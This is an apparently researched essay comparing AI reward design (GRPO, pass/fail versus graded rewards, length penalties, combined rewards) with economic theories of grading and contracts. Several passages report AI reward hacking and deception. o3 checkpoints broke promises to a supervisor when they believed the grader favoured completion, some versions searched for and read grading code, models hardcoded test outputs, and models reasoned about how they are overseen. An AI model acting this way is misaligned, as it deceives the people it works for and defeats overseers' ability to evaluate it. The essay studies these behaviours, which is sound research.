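Training with rewards can produce a model that reliably earns high rewards without pursuing them, thinking about them or even having a concept of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) credits this point to Alex Turner. A shorter account of the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a model that has learned always to skip difficult software tests. It might keep skipping them after being told that they no longer counted. By contrast, a student who skipped homework to save time for a graded exam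 would reconsider if the teacher cancelled the exam.

Højmark and colleagues used this difference to measure how far a model pursues reward. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

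They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The two authorities need opposite preferences because a model told only what the grader wanted might assume its developer wanted the same.

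The late version's behavior, like a student's, depended on what it expected the grader to reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied models' written reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. Their OpenAI post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, reports that this reasoning increased during parts of the training of o3 and newer models. It appears to be rare in ordinary use. In the LessWrong discussion *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a commenter quotes rates of about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, but suspects these are undercounts.

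Researchers disagree about what such behavior means. In another LessWrong discussion, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a critic argues that a Claude model acts more as if it were obeying an overpowering urge than pursuing a goal, even the goal of fooling a careless judge. One of the researchers replies by pointing to the experiment with contrasting beliefs. That experiment is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected the o3 versions, but it covered only particular coding and honesty tasks, and OpenAI did not release those versions.

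A model like the late version of o3 could aim for a pass mark that none of its answers had reached, or avoid work it expected the grader to ignore. If it did, the economic models would describe its behavior better. Højmark and colleagues' documents described the grader's preferences but not the number of levels in its scale, so they don't show whether a model would try harder under a coarse scale or a fine one.

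### Effort

Dubey and Geanakoplos's case for coarse grades is not a reason to make a model's rewards coarser, because it depends on students who want to outrank each other. In GRPO, the advantages in a group add up to zero, just as status does in a class, but all the answers come from one model, which loses nothing when one of its answers ranks below another. In the status model, a possible tie with a stronger classmate also gives a weaker student a reason to work, whereas a tie in training removes a difference that the model could have learned from.

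Promising a model a reward doesn't seem to improve its results either. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested two language models on 60 checkable tasks, in 240 runs. Adding incentives to the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Changing the resources available for a task, which can include a stronger model or more computation, raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. An experiment this small could easily miss a gain of a few percentage points, and Su cites earlier work in which emotional wording did change models' outputs.

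The strong incentive near a pass mark has a much closer counterpart in AI training. If a student passes with probability p, and luck follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal), a little extra work raises the chance of passing by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). When a pass/fail reward trains a model, the average push towards passing answers is also proportional to p(1 − p), unless the training formula divides by the spread of the group's rewards. If it does, the push in a large group is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The table scales each quantity to equal 100 at a 50% pass rate.

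| Chance of passing | Student's gain from extra work, or push without division | Push with division |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 64 | 80 |
| 5% | 19 | 44 |
| 1% | 4 | 20 |

Dividing by the spread thus preserves more of the signal from hard prompts than a pass mark does of a weak student's incentive. But real training uses small groups, and at a 1% pass rate most groups contain no pass.

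Schools under pressure seem to have concentrated on pupils close to the required standard, and a developer can also choose where to use computing power. *Knapsack RL* (2025) studies how to divide a fixed number of sampled answers between prompts when rewards are 0 or 1. Suppose a developer can sample 64 answers to two prompts with pass rates of 50% and 2%. With 32 answers each, the first prompt almost certainly yields both passes and fails, and the second does so 48% of the time. Moving 24 answers to the harder prompt raises its chance to 68% and leaves the other's at 99%. Unlike in the schools, the extra effort here goes to the harder case, but this doesn't help when a prompt is too hard. At a pass rate of 0.01%, even 1,000 answers would contain no pass 90% of the time, so the developer would do better to leave that prompt for later.

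Students who are sure to pass may do less work, as those at Wellesley apparently did. Training doesn't encourage a model to do the same, because a prompt it always passes produces no update. A length penalty changes this by lowering the reward for long answers, and the model then cuts back only where it was likely to pass anyway. Suppose long answers lose 0.1 points. On an easy prompt where long answers pass 95% of the time and short ones 90%, the average rewards are 0.85 and 0.90, so training favors short answers and accuracy falls. On a hard prompt where long answers pass 60% of the time and short ones 30%, the average rewards are 0.50 and 0.30, so training favors long answers.

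### Sorting

Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument for coarse certificates depends on candidates being able to choose not to be certified. Workers in contract theory usually have the same choice. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) describes the standard model, in which a worker sees the terms and decides whether to accept them. An AI model can't opt out of grading during training, because the evaluator can score even a refusal to answer. A developer therefore has no reason to use a coarse scale to encourage participation.

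Coarse grades still hide useful differences when developers use scores to choose between options. For example, a developer may want to know which of two model versions writes slightly better answers. If answer quality is normally distributed, comparing pass rates takes 1.57 times as many test questions as comparing average scores, even when half of the answers pass. If only 2.3% pass, it takes about 7.6 times as many.

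The same problem affects the choice of prompts. If a model passes a prompt 10% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 43% of the time. In those cases, a developer who discards prompts with no passes would lose one the model could have learned from.

Developers can keep exact scores for choosing between versions and train on coarser rewards, which teachers often can't do. This makes the developer more like Holmstrom's employer, who decides what each result is worth, but the training formula rescales the rewards and so limits the developer's control.

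### Gaming

Just as students can prepare for the questions they expect instead of learning the subject, a model can write a program that passes the tests without solving the task. A program that stores the expected outputs for all five of its tests gets full marks on either a coarse or a fine scale, but partial credit can make this trick easier to learn. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of storing the right output for any given test, independently of the other tests. Only one answer in 100,000 would store all five, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never reinforce the trick. With partial credit, 41% of answers would receive some reward for storing at least one output, and training could gradually build up to storing all five.

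This protection weakens if a model looks for the tests. Højmark and colleagues report that some versions of o3 searched for and read the grading program in up to a third of attempts on their reward-seeking tests. Such a model could find all five outputs at once.

AI systems can also collect easy marks in training, as when *Agnostics* rewarded programs merely for running. The problem can arise even if every part of the score is accurate. Suppose one medical answer gets 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for tone, and another gets 0.7 and 1.0. A plain average favors the second answer, 0.85 to 0.70. If correctness should count for 80%, the first answer is better, 0.82 to 0.76. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines this kind of failure as a property of the combined reward, not of any one part. It occurs when the policies that earn the most combined reward are all worse, by the true standard, than some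 alternative that earns less. Scoring tone on more levels would not correct the weights. A rule that an answer must reach 0.8 for correctness before tone counts would favor the first answer, and it would make part of the reward coarser.

### Two levels for different reasons

Economists and AI researchers have both found cases where two reward levels are best, but for different reasons. In MacLeod's model, the employer punishes only the worst performance because, when nobody else can check the evaluation, any pay withheld from the employee is wasted. Giving an AI model a low reward wastes nothing comparable, since it neither saves nor costs the developer money. Viswanathan and colleagues discretize a reward model's scores so that training doesn't favor one of two equally good answers.

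Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, come closer to Levin's reason, which is a limit on the size of the reward. They describe a game in which a developer first chooses the reward model and the language model then makes its best response, and they call this conceptually related to contract design. Rewards must stay between 0 and a maximum B, and a KL penalty of strength β keeps the model near its original answers. In their solution, the model multiplies each answer's original probability by

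e^(reward/β)

and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward gives B to every answer above a pass mark and 0 to every answer below it. The pass mark must equal the average quality that the model reaches under that same reward.

The next table applies their formula to bad, mediocre and excellent answers, worth 0, 0.5 and 1. B/β is 2, so the maximum reward, B, multiplies an answer's weight by about 7.4. The graded reward gives a mediocre answer half of B.

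| Original shares of bad, mediocre and excellent answers | Graded reward | Only excellent answers pass | Mediocre answers pass too |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 50%, 49% and 1% | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The best two-level reward gives higher average quality than the graded one in both rows. However, the right pass mark depends on what the model already writes, and a badly chosen one does worse than the graded reward. When excellent answers are rare, refusing credit to mediocre ones leaves the model with many bad answers.

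These results assume that the evaluator knows each answer's true quality, so they don't depend on coarse grades hiding the evaluator's errors. Wang and colleagues also found a hard cutoff too sensitive in practice, because a small change in a score can reverse the reward. It also gives many different answers the same reward. They replaced it with a smooth curve that is steepest at the pass mark, similar to Fu and colleagues' bounded reward. The curve gave the highest average reward in all six of Wang and colleagues' comparisons. But in those tests, the method steered already trained models as they generated text, so the results don't show that it improves training.

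### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with employment contracts and argues that both leave gaps for similar reasons. A contract can't cover every situation because its writers don't foresee them all, drafting takes effort, and a court can't verify some of what matters.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe where the comparison fails. A human worker brings their own goals, while a designer sets an AI system's goal and, in principle, shares it. The two conflict when the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. People also fill gaps in a contract with laws and customs. A worker paid per box will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over. Language models learn about many customs from text, but the o3 versions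 that broke their promises show that a model can know a custom without following it.

The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that it can be better to pay a teacher a fixed salary than to pay for test results, because rewarding results draws effort away from skills that tests don't measure, such as creative problem-solving. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this to AI models. It assumes that a model behaves as if it divided a fixed amount of effort between different qualities, influenced partly by the evaluation and partly by the designer's true goal. Under this assumption, the model puts too little effort into whatever the evaluator doesn't measure.

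Suppose three qualities matter equally, the evaluator measures two of them, and the evaluation and the true goal have equal influence. If each quality grows with the square root of effort, the unmeasured one gets 11% of the effort instead of 33%, and ends up 42% lower. Adding more levels to the two measured scores would not change this. The result depends on a fixed budget of effort, though, and training that improves a model's reasoning might raise all three qualities at once.

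Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest weakening the reward for a measurable task when it might crowd out others. Developers can't do this in GRPO by halving every reward, because GRPO's normalization cancels the change. They could instead strengthen the KL penalty, stop training earlier or give the measured task less weight in a combined reward.

### Contracts with companies that run models

Grading results apply more directly when a customer pays a company to run a model, because the company can foresee payment and choose what to supply. It may secretly use a cheaper model or less computation. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies contracts that pay the company a share of the value of its answers. The company chooses both the model and how many tokens to spend, and each extra token improves quality less than the one before.

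Even when payment rises smoothly with quality, the quality a company delivers can jump, because the company has only two models to choose from. Suppose a cheap model can reach at most 60 points of quality and a strong one 90, and the company needs a share of at least 5% to start using the cheap model and 10% for the strong one. By Sreenivas and Larson's formulas, a company that gets 41% uses the cheap model and delivers 53 points, while one that gets 42% uses the strong model and delivers 69. The customer does best by paying just enough to make the company switch to the strong model.

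Threshold payments can also be best when the budget is limited. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which Saig and colleagues found this for contracts that pay someone to train a classifier. As in Levin's model, the limit on payment favors a coarse reward.

In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig and colleagues let the customer start with a cheap, coarse check, such as the length of an answer, and pay for a detailed evaluation only after certain results. Detailed evaluation can cost more than it is worth. In one of their examples, good work is worth 2 to the customer and costs the company 1, but the customer can recognize it only through an inspection that costs another 1. This leaves the customer with nothing. If the cheap check and the detailed evaluation are independent, the cheapest contract that motivates the company to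 use its most expensive model needs to pay for only one combination of results.

A developer could use the same order in training by running cheap tests first and sending only the answers that pass to an expensive judge. If 30% of answers pass, this cuts judge calls by 70%, but the model would learn nothing from a group in which every answer failed the cheap tests.
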